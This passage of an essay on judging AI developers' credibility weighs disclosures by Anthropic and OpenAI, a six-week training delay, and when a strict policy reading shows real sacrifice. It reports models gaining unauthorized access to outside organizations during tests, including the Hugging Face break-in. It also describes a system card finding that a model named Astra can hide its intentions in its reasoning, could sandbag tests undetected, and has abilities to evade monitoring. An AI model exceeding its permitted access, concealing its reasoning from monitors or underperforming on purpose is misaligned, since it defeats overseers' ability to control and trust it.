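A developer can also act against its interests by admitting that it broke its policy. Anthropic disclosed that it finished its 2024 evaluations three days late. Outsiders would probably never have learned this otherwise, so the admission shows some willingness to report bad news. But the failure was so small that admitting it may have improved Anthropic's reputation, and it also helped justify the longer interval in the new policy.

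In 2026, The Next Web reported a potentially more serious case, in which Anthropic had run 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off. The figure presumably came from Anthropic, since nobody outside the company could have counted those chats. Whether or not the practice broke the policy, disclosing it is better evidence of candor than disclosing a three-day delay, because it exposed Anthropic to harder questions.

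Anthropic also disclosed in July 2026 that three of its models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations during tests. By then OpenAI had made its disclosure about Hugging Face, and other developers could expect to be asked whether the same thing had happened to them. The affected organizations might also have found out themselves. Anthropic admitted to configuring the tests badly, not to breaking its policy.

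OpenAI's disclosures about Hugging Face show that a disclosure is less of a sign of honesty when the facts would have come out anyway. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible, and Hugging Face's own investigation found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI could hardly have kept its role secret for long, so its public statement on 21 July is weak evidence of its honesty.

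OpenAI's later admissions are more informative. In late May, one of its teams had seen signs of the models' messages and unauthorized internet access. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the same cybersecurity test, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with these failures, as OpenAI must have expected. The company might have been less open without outside investigators, since METR and Redwood Research published their own findings on the same day.

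An admission in the Astra system card is harder to explain away because it weakens OpenAI's own case that its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI relies partly on reading the model's written reasoning to catch bad behavior, and it found that Astra can hide its intentions there better than GPT-5.6 Sol can. If the model secretly tried to do badly on a test, OpenAI wrote, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". The UK AI Security Institute had separately found abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring, so part of the problem might have become public anyway. OpenAI still released Astra, on the grounds that monitors that could also see the model's actions did much better in some tests and that Astra broke safety rules less often than its predecessor.

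### Six weeks of delay for two or three days

At the end of November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, so it could improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. In that respect it looks more voluntary than OpenAI's two-week pause.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 8 to 12 hours for each week of delay. One likely reason the effect is shorter than the delay is that Anthropic's smaller experiments and its competitors' work continue in the meantime.

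The forecast measures how much time the public gains from the delay, not how much Anthropic loses. Releasing a model late could cost the company a lot of revenue and still barely slow the field. So the forecast is a good reason to doubt that the delay makes the world much safer, but Anthropic may still have made a sacrifice.

The delay is weak evidence about how Anthropic reads its policy, because the company didn't present it as something the policy required. Amodei described the company's actions as voluntary first steps toward the laws he was proposing. They suggest a general willingness to slow down, but don't show how Anthropic would interpret the clauses about competitors if a strict reading set it back six months.

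In the same essay, Amodei explains how the benefits of responsible behavior offset its cost. Many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that customers and the media sometimes respond similarly. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Both claims can be true, but the first weakens the second as evidence of Anthropic's motives, because the better his strategy works, the less each responsible act costs the company.

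### When is a costly reading strong evidence?

The invented company with 200 pharmaceutical customers could decide that "release" does cover its sale, and wait for outside testing. Suppose each week of waiting costs it $20 million, and its reputation for caution brings in $80 million through easier hiring, new customers and friendlier regulators.

| Length of testing | Cost of waiting | Value of the reputation | Net result |
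|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | $60 million | $80 million | $20 million gain |
| 20 weeks | $400 million | $80 million | $320 million loss |

A company that cares only about profit would choose the strict reading if the testing takes less than four weeks, the point where the cost of the delay equals the benefit. Outsiders therefore can't infer a company's motives if it chooses that reading when testing takes three weeks, but if it does so when testing takes twenty, they can infer that it cares about something besides profit. They can't calculate the break-even point accurately for a real developer, but they can ask whether a delay was long enough that a company interested only in profit would have refused it.

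When a developer reads a clause against its own interests, that is evidence of credibility only if a more lenient reading would have avoided that outcome. OpenAI's shutdown of the July model doesn't qualify, because OpenAI would have had to stop using that model under any reading. Its Critical rating for Astra is stronger evidence, since the words "many" and "hardened" left room for a more lenient reading.

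The developer can make the comparison easier by publishing the lenient reading it rejected and an estimate of the delay and lost sales the strict one will cause. An evaluator working inside the company could check the estimate against the planned release date and sales forecasts. Without those figures, a company can describe an ordinary engineering delay as a sacrifice for safety.

A strict reading is even stronger evidence if the company keeps to it when doing so requires a greater sacrifice. Suppose OpenAI's next model shows possible Critical capability, no safeguards are ready, and a competitor is about to launch. If OpenAI again treats "cannot rule out" as enough, and this time stops all development of the model, a cynical explanation will be much harder to believe. If it instead decides that the promise requires a firm finding, it will look as if OpenAI held the reading it adopted in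 August only while the sacrifice was small.

Even a large sacrifice shows only that the developer is sincere. A company could delay a model for a year because it had misread its own policy, or because it had protected against the wrong danger. Outsiders would still have to compare the developer's reading with the policy's text.
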